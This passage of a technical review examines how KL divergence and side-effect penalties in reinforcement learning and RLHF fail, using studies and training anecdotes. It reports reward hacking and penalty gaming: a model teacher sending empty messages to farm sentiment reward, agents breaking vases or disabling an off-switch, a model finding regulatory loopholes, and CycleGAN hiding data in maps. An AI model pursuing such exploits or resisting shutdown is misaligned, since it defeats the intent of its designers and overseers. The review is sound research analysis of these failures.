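The penalty was essential with the ordinary reward model but lowered the win rate by 4.8 percentage points with the pessimistic one. The best policy from the pessimistic model also had a KL divergence from the reference more than ten times that of the best policy from the ordinary model, so a large divergence is not always a sign of overoptimisation.

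However, the two best win rates differ by only 0.6 points, which suggests that a cautious reward model can replace the penalty, but not that it leads to much better summaries. The judge is also an imperfect stand-in for people. In a second task, writing positive film reviews, Xu and colleagues knew the true reward because the same model labelled the training data and scored the results. The pessimistic method without a penalty scored 98.3, compared with 91.8 for an ordinary reward model with a KL penalty.

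The rise from 7.2% to 40.2% doesn't contradict the OpenAI study, which found no benefit from a KL penalty at a given divergence. Xu and colleagues compared finished runs, and their unpenalised run had moved about 20 times as far as the penalised one. A penalty can keep a run from going too far and still give no better result than stopping an unpenalised run in time. Laidlaw and colleagues' unpenalised results also come from finished runs, so they don't contradict the OpenAI study either.

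This does not explain why the penalty also failed to help finished runs in *Examining Reasoning LLMs-as-Judges in Non-Verifiable LLM Post-Training*. The paper's penalty weights may have been too small. The best policy depends on the reward divided by the weight λ, so a weight of 0.1 can be strong for one reward model and weak for another whose scores vary more.

*Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback* also changes the reward instead of adding a KL penalty, on the grounds that the penalty leaves a bad proxy unrepaired. In its method, an imagined adversary can change the rewards for each prompt by up to δ in total. The method trains the policy to minimise its worst-case regret, which is the most it could fall short of the best policy under the altered rewards.

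The adversary can do the most damage by raising the reward for one response that has a high proxy reward but that the policy seldom gives. The best policy therefore spreads its probability over several highly rated responses. In the chatbot example from the first section, where emoji answers have a proxy reward of 2 and plain answers have 1, the best policy gives emoji answers 75% of the time at δ = 2 and 55% at δ = 10.

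On the paper's benchmark, this method reached a peak gold reward of 1.43, compared with 1.20 for PPO and 1.27 for GRPO, another common training algorithm. A robust method that maximises the worst-case reward, instead of minimising regret, reached 0.79. Overly pessimistic hedging can therefore do more harm than good. These are peak values, so they do not show how far each method's gold reward fell afterwards.

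The regret method differs less from a KL penalty than the paper's criticism suggests. By duality, a KL penalty also changes the reward, since the adversary's best move subtracts λ · log(π/π0) from each response's reward. The main difference is that a stronger KL penalty moves the policy towards the reference policy, whereas a larger δ moves it towards giving all responses equally often. In the chatbot example, the regret method gives emoji answers at least half the time however large δ is, but a very strong KL penalty brings them back to 10%. Neither method corrects the proxy, because neither adds information about which responses the reward model overrates.

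### How much hedging remains in practice

The penalised policy in the chatbot example hedges by dividing its choices between two answers. GX-Chen, Prakash and colleagues (2025), in *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, show that little of this variety may remain at the penalty weights people often use. Under the best penalised policy, the odds of one response y1 against another response y2 are

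π(y1)/π(y2) = [π0(y1)/π0(y2)] · exp[(r(y1) − r(y2))/λ]

With λ = 0.001, which the paper describes as a common setting, a reward difference of 0.1 multiplies the odds of the higher-scoring response over the lower-scoring one by about 10^43. A perfectly optimised policy would almost never give the lower-scoring response, even if the difference were only noise in the reward model.

If two responses have equal rewards, their odds relative to each other stay the same as under the reference policy, whatever the value of λ. Equal rewards are common in mathematics, where an automatic checker may give every correct solution a reward of 1. A correct solution that is 15 times less likely than another under the reference policy remains 15 times less likely after training.

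GX-Chen and colleagues also tested the formula in a simulation with two good responses. One had a reward of 0.75 and was more common under the reference policy, while the other had a reward of 1. The formula predicts that the policy will start to favour the second response when λ falls below 0.132. In the simulation, the switch occurred between λ = 0.15 and λ = 0.10. According to the ICLR 2026 abstract of *KL-Regularized Reinforcement Learning is Designed to Mode Collapse*, common settings tend to concentrate the policy on a single high-reward region, regardless of the training algorithm.

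*Adversarial Training for Process Reward Models* (2025) concludes that a KL penalty prevents mode collapse, the loss of variety in a model's outputs. Its proof uses the same solution and shows that every action keeps a probability above zero if the reference policy gives it one. The two results are compatible, though they seem to conflict, because an action with a probability of 10^−43 is still possible but will practically never be chosen. *Expected Return Causes Outcome-Level Mode Collapse in Reinforcement Learning* (2026) attributes the collapse to maximising average reward. On this account, a KL penalty opposes the collapse but needs careful tuning to prevent it.

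A small λ also limits the size of the errors that the guarantee covers, since no cut can exceed λ · log(1/π0). Suppose the reference policy gives a long solution a log-probability of −200. With λ = 0.001, the largest possible cut to its reward is 0.2. If the checker accepts this solution, giving it a reward of 1 when its true reward is 0, the error is five times the largest cut, so the guarantee does not cover it.

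To restore variety, GX-Chen and colleagues adjusted the rewards of all responses above a quality threshold so that the best policy produces them equally often. This improved quality and diversity in language models and in models that generate chemical structures. Spreading probability among highly rated responses protects against reward errors only if some of those responses are truly good.

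## Experiments on whether optimisers find gaps in penalties

Under the test set out earlier, a result is evidence of penalty exploitation only if the computed penalty is low and an independent measure shows the discouraged behaviour. A run without the penalty also helps show whether the penalty changed anything. Experiments in small simulated worlds come closest to meeting this standard. Experiments on language models use more realistic systems, but their evidence is less complete.

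### A teacher that falls silent

Cohen and colleagues proved that an agent can stay close to an imitation of people while acting as people never would, and then looked for the same effect in a language model. They used the base version of Mixtral 8x7B, which has learned only to predict text. Mixtral writes both sides of a conversation between a teacher and a student. Reinforcement learning adjusts the teacher, while the student stays fixed. Each time the student finishes a reply, a separate model rates how positive it sounds, from 0 to 1, and this rating is the teacher's reward. The conversation ends after 256 tokens.

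The reference policy is Mixtral itself. Cohen and colleagues first tried an ordinary KL penalty but could not find a weight that worked. Once the teacher discovered a rewarding strategy, the reward outweighed the penalty, and a penalty large enough to prevent this stopped the teacher from learning at all. So they built a hard limit of 10 or 20 nats of KL divergence per conversation into the network, raising it gradually from zero during training.

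With 20 nats, the teacher learned to send empty messages. The student then usually said nothing either, and the sentiment model gives an empty reply a neutral 0.5. Empty messages are short, so many of these rewards fit into one conversation. The teacher used much of its 20 nats on the first few messages. Once silence was the pattern of the conversation, Mixtral's own predictions favoured more of it, so continuing used very few nats. The teacher also switched from double to single line spacing, which again used nats only once and made room for still more replies.

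A budget of 10 nats was too small to guarantee silence or allow the change in spacing. The teacher still used almost all of it to move towards silence, with moderate success. Cohen and colleagues ran four experiments with this budget and discarded one in which the teacher earned much less reward than in the others.

They then asked another language model, GPT-3.5 Turbo, to compare pairs of conversations. The table shows how often it chose the first teacher named in each row, with margins of error between 2 and 5 percentage points.

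| Comparison | Judged better | Judged more complex or unpredictable |
|---|---|---|
| Budget 20 against the base model | 11.3% | 4.0% |
| Budget 10 against the base model | 15.3% | 29.0% |
| Budget 20 against budget 10 | 17.7% | 14.3% |

These judgements show that the conversations got worse, but a KL budget without a gap could have allowed the same decline if it was too weak. The budget had a gap only if the teacher was further from real teachers than from Mixtral.

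Cohen and colleagues support this with a calculation. If a policy always does something that the reference does once in N conversations, its KL divergence from the reference is at least log N, which is 10 nats when N is about 22,000. They find it implausible that even one in 22,000 of the conversations in Mixtral's training data has a teacher who repeatedly fails to reply to remarks like "I didn't want to bother you." If they are right, the policy's divergence from the people who wrote the data exceeds 10 nats, although its divergence from Mixtral does not.

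This is a reasonable guess, but nobody counted the conversations. The arithmetic also holds strictly only for a pattern that appears in every conversation. If repeated silence appeared in half of the budget-10 conversations, it would have to be rarer than about one in two billion among people for the divergence to exceed 10 nats. For an always-silent teacher with a budget of 20 nats, the corresponding figure is one in 485 million. The experiment therefore shows that a gap is likely but does not measure it.

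Cohen and colleagues also retrained the teachers on conversations of 512 tokens with the same total KL budget, which halved the budget per token. Silence stayed about as frequent with a budget of 10 and became more frequent with a budget of 20. Reporting a low KL divergence per token can therefore be misleading, because a policy can diverge once to change the course of a conversation and then follow the new course with almost no further divergence.

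The experiment supports only part of the reasoning behind the theorem. It shows that reinforcement learning can amplify a simple behaviour that an imitator does not rule out, but not that policies become simple because they are close to optimal, which the theorem also depends on. Cohen and colleagues describe the result as bad but not catastrophic. The set-up may also have contributed to the result, because the student nearly always produced its most likely next token, which would make a shared silence easy to sustain.

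### Lowering a penalty by undoing useful work

In a simulated world, researchers can define the harm exactly. The clearest simulated experiments use side-effect penalties, which measure changes to the agent's surroundings rather than to its policy. *Penalizing side effects using stepwise relative reachability* (Krakovna, Orseau and colleagues, 2018) defines such a penalty as λ times the deviation of the current state from a baseline state. Designers must choose the baseline and how to measure deviation, and either choice can leave a gap in the penalty.

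One natural baseline is the state the world would be in if the agent had never acted. Krakovna and colleagues tested this inaction baseline in a small grid world with a vase on a conveyor belt. The vase breaks if it reaches the end, and the agent gets a reward of 50 for taking it off. The vase is broken in the baseline, so an agent that saves it receives a penalty at every later step for the difference. The best plan is to take the vase off the belt, collect the reward and put it back, a behaviour called offsetting.

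Suppose the deviation is 0.1 per step while the vase is intact. With λ = 1, the total penalty is 1.5 if the agent leaves the vase safe for 15 steps and 0.2 if it puts the vase back after two. Changing λ multiplies both penalties by the same factor, so breaking the vase gives the lower penalty for any positive λ.

Krakovna and colleagues scored the agents with a performance function that the agents could not observe, where 1 is the desired behaviour and 0 is the undesired behaviour. An agent with no penalty scored 0.98. Agents with the inaction baseline scored 0 when the penalty measured how quickly they could reach other states, even with the best of eight penalty weights between 0.1 and 300. The agent avoided offsetting with some versions of the penalty that ignore reversible changes, because taking a vase off a belt is reversible and those versions do not penalise it.

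This is penalty exploitation because breaking the vase lowers the computed penalty, while the hidden score records the damage. The agent without a penalty leaves the vase alone, so the penalty created the reason to break it.

Comparing the world with its starting state causes a different problem. In another grid world, a conveyor belt carries a dish of sushi to a hungry person. An agent with no penalty scored 0.8 and mostly left the dish alone. With the starting-state baseline, agents using two of the three deviation measures scored 0 because they took the sushi off the belt. Once the person eats the sushi, the world can never return to its starting state, so an agent can reduce its penalty by preventing the meal.

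A third grid world contains a different kind of gap. The agent has to push a box out of its way, either into a corner, where it gets stuck for good, or to the side, where the agent could still move it. The simplest deviation measure depends only on whether the agent can return to the exact baseline state. It can't after either push, so both receive the maximum penalty of 1, and the agent takes the shorter route and pushes the box into the corner. It scored 0, as did an agent with no penalty. The penalty measures the wrong thing, but the agent doesn't get a low penalty as a result, because the penalty has no effect on which way it pushes the box.

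In *Conservative Agency*, Turner, Hadfield-Menell and Tadepalli (2019) ran similar tests on a penalty called attainable utility preservation. They give the agent a set of randomly generated extra reward functions. For each one, they estimate how much reward the agent could collect after its proposed action and after doing nothing. The penalty is the sum of the absolute differences between these estimates, divided by a scaling factor. The idea is that breaking or blocking things changes the agent's ability to pursue many goals, probably including the one its designers really want.

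Their agents also faced a vase on a conveyor belt, a moving pallet they should not block, and an off-switch they should not disable. Each failure incurred a hidden penalty of 2 points. The table shows which versions avoided the bad outcome.

| Version | Puts the vase back | Blocks the pallet | Disables the off-switch |
|---|---|---|---|
| No penalty | No | No | Yes |
| Full method | No | No | No |
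| Inaction baseline | Yes | No | No |
| Starting-state baseline | No | Yes | Yes |
| Penalty only for lost abilities | No | No | Yes |
| No look-ahead | No | No | Yes |

Every version with a penalty also passed two other tests that the unpenalised agent failed. In one, the agent had to avoid trapping a crate, and in the other, it had to avoid bumping into a person. The penalties were therefore useful even when one design choice created a bad incentive elsewhere.

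The environments in these experiments were tiny, and the researchers built several of them to contain the loophole being studied. Many of the agents had a perfect model of their environment. The experiments show that the loopholes are optima of the penalised objectives and that simple algorithms find them, but they don't show how often such loopholes would occur in a realistic task.

### Repairs and their remaining gaps

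The full method in the table avoids offsetting with a stepwise inaction baseline, which compares each action with doing nothing at that step, starting from the agent's current state. The agent incurs a penalty once, when it takes the vase off the belt. An intact vase is then part of the new baseline, so putting it back does not reduce the penalty. In the vase world of Krakovna and colleagues, every penalty with this baseline performed well.

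The repair creates a gap for effects that arrive later. In the off-switch world, the agent shuts down unless it disables the switch within the first two steps. Suppose the only extra reward function gives 1 for each step that the agent stays on, with later rewards discounted by a factor of 0.996 per step. The agent can collect 250 in total if it disables the switch now, or 249 if it does nothing now and disables the switch at the next step. Before scaling, the penalty is the difference between these totals, which is only 1, even though disabling the switch determines whether the agent runs indefinitely or shuts down.

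Turner and colleagues close this gap by simulating several steps of inaction after each alternative. One simulated agent is still running at the end and the other has shut down, so the penalty is large. The simulation needs a model of the environment, which is why the version without look-ahead failed. It compares the outcomes at a single later moment, so it misses anything that happens afterwards. Krakovna and colleagues instead add up the differences over all later moments.

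The method also assumes that doing nothing is safe. Krakovna and colleagues describe a self-driving car on a winding road, where doing nothing at any moment would cause a crash. The agent then gets no penalty for spilling coffee in the car, because the crash in the baseline would have spilled it anyway.

Removing every incentive to undo things can also do harm. *Challenges for Using Impact Regularizers to Avoid Negative Side Effects* (Lindner, Matoba and Meulemans, 2021) discusses an agent that opens the front door to go shopping. If the door stays open, the wind will knock over a vase. A stepwise penalty with simulated look-ahead penalises the agent for the vase when it opens the door, and closing the door does not cancel that penalty, so the agent has no reason to prevent the damage. Flo, writing for the Alignment Newsletter, calls this a trade-off between penalising delayed effects and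 avoiding the incentive to offset.

*Avoiding Side Effects By Considering Future Tasks* (2020) gives the agent an extra reward for remaining able to carry out possible future tasks. According to Lindner and colleagues, the proposal permits all offsetting and relies on designers to keep rewarding the agent while its task stays complete, so that the agent would lose reward if it broke a vase it had rescued. They object that a reward large enough to protect the finished task might also outweigh any side effects of finishing it. Some tasks also have no clear finished state, and an agent that keeps earning reward after finishing has a reason to resist being switched off. They conclude that offsetting is still unsolved, and the 2020 paper leaves open whether its proposal creates other bad incentives.

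An agent might also avoid a penalty on its own power by delegating. *Low-impact agency* (Naiff and Goel, 2023) reviews this argument. Such a penalty measures what the agent itself can achieve, so if the agent builds a second agent that it does not control, the second agent can gain power without increasing the first agent's measured abilities. This works against penalties for gaining abilities but not against penalties for losing them. The review reports no experiment in which an agent found this loophole.

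*Calibrating Conservatism for Scalable Oversight* (2026) generalises attainable utility preservation and tunes the penalty weight λ while the system runs, with a statistical guarantee on the long-run rate of undesirable outcomes. This addresses a penalty that is too weak or too strong, but it would not by itself fix the problem with the inaction baseline, under which every positive weight gives the agent a reason to break the vase.

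### Penalties in simulated regulations

Language models can search for loopholes in much richer rules than those of a grid world. Liu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Large Language Models Hack Rewards, and Society*, built SocioHack, a set of 72 simulated institutions with written regulations and scoring rules. For 32 of them, the researchers took real regulations and removed later amendments. They trained a 30-billion-parameter model to write strategies that score well, without telling it to look for loopholes, and checked which of the missing amendments would have closed the loopholes it used.

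The penalties in SocioHack are scoring rules, such as 10 points off when a platform removes a post and 100 points off for a suspended account. They are part of the reward and do not measure how far a policy has moved from a reference policy. The experiment therefore does not directly test KL penalties, but it shows what happens when a system optimises against written deductions.

Training led the model to loopholes covered by 61% of the missing amendments. In an example about airline tickets, the traveller earns a point for every dollar saved, and the airline can suspend frequent flyer accounts or confiscate miles if the traveller breaks its conditions. The model recommended "hidden city" tickets, where a passenger buys a cheaper ticket to a more distant city and gets off at the connection. It also advised travelling with only hand luggage and keeping frequent flyer accounts off such bookings.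 Keeping accounts off the bookings makes the airline's penalty hard to apply, even though the traveller still does what it is supposed to discourage.

Liu, Mou and colleagues multiplied all the deductions by factors from 0 to 20 and left the gains unchanged. Larger deductions delayed the first successful loophole, but the share of amendments the model rediscovered stayed mostly flat, and the model still found most of them when deductions were 20 times their original size. The exploitation claim predicts this result when strategies avoid triggering a deduction, because multiplying a deduction of zero leaves it at zero.

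Some of the insensitivity may come from the training method. The training reward depends on how a strategy's score ranks within its group and whether it beats the best score so far, not on the size of the score. Multiplying a deduction by 20 can therefore push a strategy to the bottom of its group but no further. The sweep's two measures, loopholes found and time to the first one, also don't show how many penalty points the strategies incurred.

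Liu, Mou and colleagues also used three sets of rules, covering insider trading, international tax and bankruptcy, to test defences that change the training itself. The figures are the average share of missing amendments that were rediscovered.

| Defence | Share rediscovered |
|---|---|
| None | 0.70 |
| Less random sampling (temperature 0.3) | 0.57 |
| KL penalty, five weights from 0.001 to 0.5 | 0.67 to 0.73 |
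| Entropy regularisation, three weights | 0.63 to 0.73 |
| Resetting the trained weights every three steps | 0.67 |

The scores for each set of rules move in steps of 0.1, which suggests about ten amendments in each. The best defence therefore stopped the model from rediscovering about four amendments out of 30, and most of the other differences are one or two amendments. Liu, Mou and colleagues conclude that these defences narrow or slow the search without changing what the reward favours.

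The reference policy can explain the weak effect of the KL penalty, so the effect doesn't show that the model exploited the penalty. Across all 32 real regulations, sampling repeatedly from the untrained model already led to 54% of the amendments. If the reference is that model, as is usual, even a perfect KL penalty can only pull the policy back towards a model that already proposes loopholes.

Longer runs provide better evidence of adaptation. The researchers ran 100 rounds in each of five environments. After each round, they turned every successful loophole into a new written rule, and strategies that broke the rules earned nothing. In the drug patent environment, the model found 64 distinct loopholes while the list grew to 58 rules. Its later strategies often kept the same trick and changed the wording to comply with the latest rule. The rules may still have had some effect, because the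 pass rate had fallen to zero by the last round in four of the five environments.

These experiments all took place in a simulator run by another language model, which also judged whether a strategy matched an amendment. People checked 100 of those judgements and agreed with 93. Liu, Mou and colleagues say that their results are evidence for a mechanism and that the failed defences show only that standard methods were insufficient in their set-up.

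### When a penalty fails to act

A penalty can also fail because the training code does not apply it properly. In *A Comedy of Estimators*, Shah, Obando-Ceron and colleagues (2025) studied two common formulas for estimating KL divergence from sampled text. K1 is log(π/π0) for each token. K3 is π0/π − 1 − log(π0/π), which is never negative and usually varies less between samples. Both give the correct KL divergence when averaged over samples from π.

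Training adjusts the network in the direction given by a gradient, and a correct estimate of this average can still produce a wrong gradient. The gradient depends on where the code puts the estimate. If the estimate is part of the reward, the algorithm makes responses with a high penalty less likely. If it is part of the loss, the function that training minimises, the software differentiates the estimate's formula and treats the sampled text as fixed.

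| Estimator and position | Gradient | Training on mathematics problems |
|---|---|---|
| K1 in the reward | Correct | Stable |
| K1 in the loss | Zero on average | Unstable in many runs |
| K3 in the reward | Biased | Partial or complete collapse |
| K3 in the loss | Biased | Stable |

K1 in the loss has no average effect because probabilities always sum to 1. Suppose a chatbot gives a plain answer with probability p and an emoji answer with probability 1 − p. As p rises, log p changes at a rate of 1/p and log(1 − p) at a rate of −1/(1 − p). Weighting each rate by how often that answer occurs gives 1 − 1 = 0. The reference policy is a constant, so it drops out. The penalty therefore adds noise without shifting the policy on average, whatever the value of λ.

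Shah and colleagues confirmed this with two language models of 7 and 8 billion parameters and penalty weights from 0.05 to 1. Stable runs with K1 in the loss gave results similar to those of training with no KL penalty. Several other runs became unstable, probably because of the added noise.

K3 in the reward does more damage, and every weight they tried led to partial or complete collapse. They attribute this to high bias and variance. To see which way the bias can go, suppose the reference takes actions A and B equally often, but the policy now takes A 99% of the time.

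| Action | Frequency under π | K1 | K3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 99% | 0.68 | 0.19 |
| B | 1% | −3.91 | 45.09 |
| Average | | 0.64 | 0.64 |

K1 and K3 both average to the true divergence. With K1 in the reward, the policy receives a bonus whenever it takes the neglected action B, which pulls it back towards the reference. K3 instead penalises B by 45λ and A by only 0.19λ, so a term meant to keep the policy near the reference makes B even rarer and pushes the policy further away.

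The training algorithm GRPO popularised putting K3 in the loss. Shah and colleagues show that this gives the gradient of the forward KL divergence, KL(π0‖π), calculated token by token. It still pulls the policy towards the reference, but it loses much of the usual KL penalty's protection against unprecedented actions. Suppose the reference takes an action once in a billion times and the policy takes it half the time. The intended divergence, KL(π‖π0), is 9.7 nats, but the forward divergence is only 0.69.

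In the main comparison, the correct gradient also gave better results. With λ = 0.05, putting K1 in the reward rather than K3 in the loss raised the 7-billion-parameter model's average scores by a relative 6% on mathematics and 19% on science questions unlike its training data. A biased penalty can still be useful. Large training runs often learn from text that a slightly older copy of the policy produced, and none of the four configurations gives a correct gradient then. K1 in the reward and K3 in the loss nevertheless stabilised such runs that were unstable without a penalty.

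An engineer who saw only the settings could easily mistake some of these failures for exploitation. With K1 in the loss and λ = 1, the policy may end up far from its reference even though the penalty looks strong. The K1 estimate would be high, accurately reflecting that distance, so the optimiser has not found a policy that scores well on the penalty. The policy would have moved because nothing restrained it. With K3 in the reward, the faulty gradient drives the policy away from the reference, but the average value of K3 rises as it moves. The vase case is different because breaking the vase does lower the computed penalty.

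A low logged value in one batch may also be an accident of sampling. In the example above, K3 reaches its correct average only because of rare samples of B. A batch of 50 samples contains no B about 60% of the time, and the logged value is then 0.19 nats instead of 0.64. Shah and colleagues checked the gradients on a toy model of binary sequences, small enough to calculate the true gradient exactly. This kind of test can find a faulty penalty before anyone trains a large model with it, and it requires no theory about what the optimiser was exploiting.

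## Reports from training practice

Engineers also come across faulty penalties while training models for other purposes, and describe them in software guides, forum posts and collections of anecdotes. These reports can show that a failure occurs, but not how often, because nobody counts the runs in which nothing went wrong. They seldom show why it occurs, because the engineer usually hasn't done a second run with only one thing changed.

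*AI Finds A Way* (Dharna, Lu and colleagues, 2026) collects 26 anecdotes about surprising behaviour in AI systems. In one, agents playing hide-and-seek on an endless simulated plain learned to grab a wall and run away behind it forever. The researchers put a boundary around the playing area and added a penalty for going outside it. The agents stopped running away, but because both changes were in place, the anecdote can't show whether the penalty had any effect.

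*Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* describes a production system in which an optimiser rewrote a model's prompt to satisfy an AI judge. One rewrite raised the judge's pass rate for the model's explanations from 23.1% to 80.0% by adopting vocabulary that the judge tended to pass, but the model's precision at identifying defects did not change. Although this case involves a score rather than a penalty, the independent measurement of precision makes the report more useful, and few reports about penalties include a comparable measurement.

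### How a policy can earn a bonus from the KL penalty

Hugging Face's training FAQ warns that the measured KL can fall below zero, and so add to the reward, when the text isn't sampled from π. The first section showed this with a chatbot that always gives its likelier answer. The FAQ also warns about minimum lengths, which the software enforces by blocking the end token (the token a model produces to finish its response) until the response reaches the minimum.

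Suppose a model chooses at each step between two words and the end token.

| Token | Probability under π0 | Probability under π | Probability with the end token blocked | log(π/π0) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| End token | 0.10 | 0.90 | 0 | +2.20 |
| First word | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −2.20 |
| Second word | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | −2.20 |

The true KL divergence is 0.9 · 2.20 − 0.1 · 2.20 = 1.76 nats per token. But the code scores only the two words, so it records −2.20 for every token. With λ = 0.1, the policy gets a bonus of about 7 over 32 tokens. The text is the same as the reference model would produce with the end token blocked, because each word then has probability one half under either policy.

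Raising λ to 0.2 doubles the bonus to 14. Moving more probability to the end token also increases the bonus, which reaches about 22 at a probability of 0.999 with λ = 0.1. The bonus has no upper limit, so the FAQ warns that the real reward can become very small by comparison. When the response reaches the minimum length and the block ends, this policy will probably stop at once, with a penalty of only 0.22 for the end token. An engineer might therefore notice that responses keep finishing exactly at the minimum.

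A short calculation gives the general rule. If the text comes from some other distribution q, then

average of log(π/π0) under q = KL(q‖π0) − KL(q‖π)

In the example, this is 0.105 − 2.303 = −2.197. When q equals π, the last term is zero and the estimate is correct. The measured KL is negative whenever the sampled text is closer to the reference policy than to the policy being trained.

As of July 2024, the FAQ described the minimum-length case the other way round, with the end token becoming very unlikely and the other tokens very likely. That would produce a penalty. If the policy gave the end token 0.01 and each word 0.495, the measured KL would be +0.10 per token. A question on Hugging Face's forum, *Negative KL-divergence RLHF implementation*, quotes a different wording of the same passage, in which the end token becomes very likely, and that wording fits the arithmetic better.

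That wording also covers a third case. When software generates several responses together, it fills out the shorter ones with padding tokens. If the KL calculation mistakenly includes these tokens, a policy can lower its measured KL by making padding very unlikely. Giving padding a thousandth of its reference probability would contribute −6.9 per padding token, even though the policy generated none of them.

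### Whether training would find the bonus

The FAQ doesn't describe a particular run in which a policy learned to exploit this bug. Whether a policy learns to exploit the bonus depends partly on where the code puts the penalty. According to Hugging Face's *TRL documentation*, the software differentiates the KL term in the GRPO training method but not in RLOO.

If the penalty is part of the reward, the algorithm makes a token more likely when its reward is higher than expected. In the example, both words get the same bonus. By this report's calculation, the bonus at first makes both words more likely, which shrinks it, and it has no further effect once the expected reward includes it. The policy therefore can't exploit this loophole in the objective in the most direct way, but it can still gain indirectly, by choosing words that lead to passages with larger bonuses.

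The result is different if the code differentiates log(π/π0) as part of the loss. Shah and colleagues found that differentiating this term has no effect on average when the text is sampled from π. But when the end token is blocked, the average update makes the two words less likely and the end token more likely. Training then moves directly towards the loophole, and a larger λ speeds this up.

The relevant software is still in use. Hugging Face's *TRL* index listed a training FAQ in June 2026. In August 2026, the *PPO Trainer* page still described subtracting λ times the KL estimate from the reward, with log(π/π0) as the default estimator and 0.05 as the default λ. The page also offers the K3 estimator, which can't be negative. In the example, K3 would be 5.8 per word, so switching to it would penalise the policy for the shift, but using K3 in the reward caused the collapses that Shah and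 colleagues reported.

The simplest repair is to sample without restrictions. The FAQ recommends turning off the minimum length, as well as top-k and top-p sampling, which discard the least likely tokens, and reports that problems are then rare. An engineer who watches only the reward after the penalty could miss the problem. The PPO page calls this reward the ultimate objective and says that it should keep rising if training works as intended, but in the example it rises by 7 while the text stays the same. The page lists the reward model's score and the KL estimate as separate metrics, and together these would reveal the problem.

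Older software sometimes adjusted λ automatically, which changes how this failure develops. Lambert's course slides describe one such controller, from the first work on RLHF for language models. It raised λ when the measured KL was above a target and lowered it when the KL was below, by at most 2% per update. A strongly negative KL would therefore cut λ to about 13% of its starting value after 100 updates, which would shrink the bonus but also weaken any restraint on the policy. Hugging Face has since removed its version of the controller, and a fixed λ leaves the bonus at full strength.

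### A negative KL with no clear cause

A measured KL slightly below zero in one batch may be sampling noise. A large or persistent negative value means something is wrong with the calculation, but the policy didn't necessarily learn to cause it.

*Unstable PPO training*, another post on Hugging Face's forum, describes an engineer's attempt to train a model to answer questions from a passage of text. The reward came from a second model that judged whether a text answered the question. The software warned that the KL had reached −5,529.82 and suggested checking the text-generation settings. It also reported that the ratio of the current policy's probabilities for the sampled text to those of a slightly older version averaged more than two quadrillion. According to Hugging Face, this ratio should stay near 1. The run then failed because some of its numbers were no longer finite.

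The engineer tried a different number format, a minimum output length, an explicit end token and other changes, but none worked. A lower learning rate only delayed the failure. According to the FAQ, a minimum output length is one of the settings that can make KL negative.

The policy may have been collecting a bonus from a faulty penalty, or the updates may have been so large that the calculations broke down and produced a negative KL. The enormous ratio makes the second explanation at least as plausible. Repeating the run with λ = 0 would help distinguish them, since a negative KL would then add nothing to the reward. If it still appeared, the bonus could not be the cause.

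### Length, entropy and novelty

Engineers also add terms other than KL to a reward. One example from 2025 is based on the length of a model's reasoning. Hugging Face's *Paper Index*, a list of training recipes, summarises a method from *Demystifying Long Chain-of-Thought Reasoning in LLMs* that rewards a correct answer more if it is short and penalises a wrong answer less if it is long. The second rule is meant to keep the model exploring when it can't yet solve a problem.

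Models trained with length-based rewards of this kind began to repeat themselves. Repetition reduces the penalty for a wrong answer by making it longer, but it adds no exploration. This is a definition gap, because the penalty depends on length while its designers care about exploration. The remedy was a further penalty for repeated phrases. Hugging Face's example deducts up to 1 point for repeated three-word sequences. The repetition may have had other causes too, since Lambert lists it among the general signs of overoptimisation. A comparison run without the length rule would show how much of the repetition the rule caused.

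Hugging Face also recommends a fixed deduction for responses that don't finish with an end token, to encourage coherent text. The deduction depends only on whether the token is there, so a model could avoid it by emitting the token in the middle of a sentence, though this has not been reported.

An entropy bonus has a similar weakness in principle. Skywork-OR1, a family of reasoning models from 2025, used a bonus that switches on when the average entropy per token is at or below a target. But *Beyond the 80/20 Rule*, also from 2025, found that the reasoning can change direction at only a minority of tokens. Training on just the 20% of tokens with the highest entropy worked at least as well as training on all of them. A model could therefore raise its average entropy by varying its wording at the other tokens, without considering any more solutions.

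The reward-hacking cases in *AI Finds A Way* don't include a KL, length or entropy penalty. The case closest to an entropy bonus involves an agent that learned to play the video game *Pokémon Red*. To encourage exploration, its designer, Whidden, rewarded it for every screen that differed enough from the ones it had already seen. The agent left the first building and then stayed in one part of the starting town, where moving water, flowers and characters kept producing new screens. Whidden raised the threshold for what counted as new, and the agent began to explore the rest of the map. Because that one change ended the behaviour, this anecdote gives better evidence about the cause of the behaviour than most. A bonus for novelty is the same as a penalty for familiarity, apart from a constant.

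An older case in the collection is closer to penalty exploitation, although it doesn't involve reinforcement learning. CycleGAN, an image-translation system, was trained to turn aerial photographs into maps and back. A penalty on differences between the original and reconstructed photographs was meant to make it learn which parts of a photograph correspond to which parts of a map. Instead, CycleGAN hid the details of the photograph in the map as a pattern too faint to see. In one example, it reconstructed black dots on a white roof from an area of the map that looked plain grey. The penalty was low, but inspecting the maps showed that the system had not learned the intended translation.

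In another anecdote, a language model at OpenAI, trained to produce positive text, steered every story it was given towards a wedding party. Dharna and colleagues attribute this to the reward model, which gave weddings unusually high scores. They don't mention a penalty, so the case is evidence only of overoptimisation.

### Recipes without a KL penalty

Several recent recipes omit the KL penalty, which avoids the problem of a faulty one. Hugging Face's index lists λ = 0 for five methods from 2025: DAPO, Dr. GRPO, GSPO, GMPO and Lite PPO. Two other well-known recipes, for DeepSeek-R1 and INTELLECT-2, use λ = 0.001. At that weight, the penalty for moving 100 nats from the reference is 0.1, a tenth of the reward for a correct answer if that reward is 1.

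These recipes train models to reason, mostly on problems whose answers a program can check. The DAPO paper drops the penalty on the grounds that a model learning to reason at length has to move far from its starting point anyway. The Dr. GRPO paper argues that rule-based checkers stay reliable as the policy changes, whereas a learned reward model may not, and that removing the reference model saves memory and computing time. Neither paper gives exploitation of the penalty as a reason, so the trend towards λ = 0 is not evidence for the exploitation claim. It fits the robustness claim better, since a hedge against reward error is less useful when the designers trust the reward. By contrast, most RLHF implementations still use the penalty, according to Lambert.

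Removing the penalty also makes some sampling settings safer. The Lite PPO recipe keeps only the 100 most likely tokens at each step, a form of the top-k sampling that the FAQ warns about. With λ = 0, any error this causes in the measured KL doesn't affect the reward. These recipes still limit the size of each update, as PPO does, but many small updates can add up to a large change.

Recipes that keep a penalty now have another source of error besides restricted sampling. Many systems generate text with a separate program built for speed. Hugging Face warns that this program and the training code can give significantly different probabilities for the same token, even with the same network weights. The text then comes from a slightly different policy than the one in the formula, as it does when the end token is blocked. The usual correction weights each piece of text by its probability under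 the training code divided by its probability under the generating program, often with a cap of about 2.

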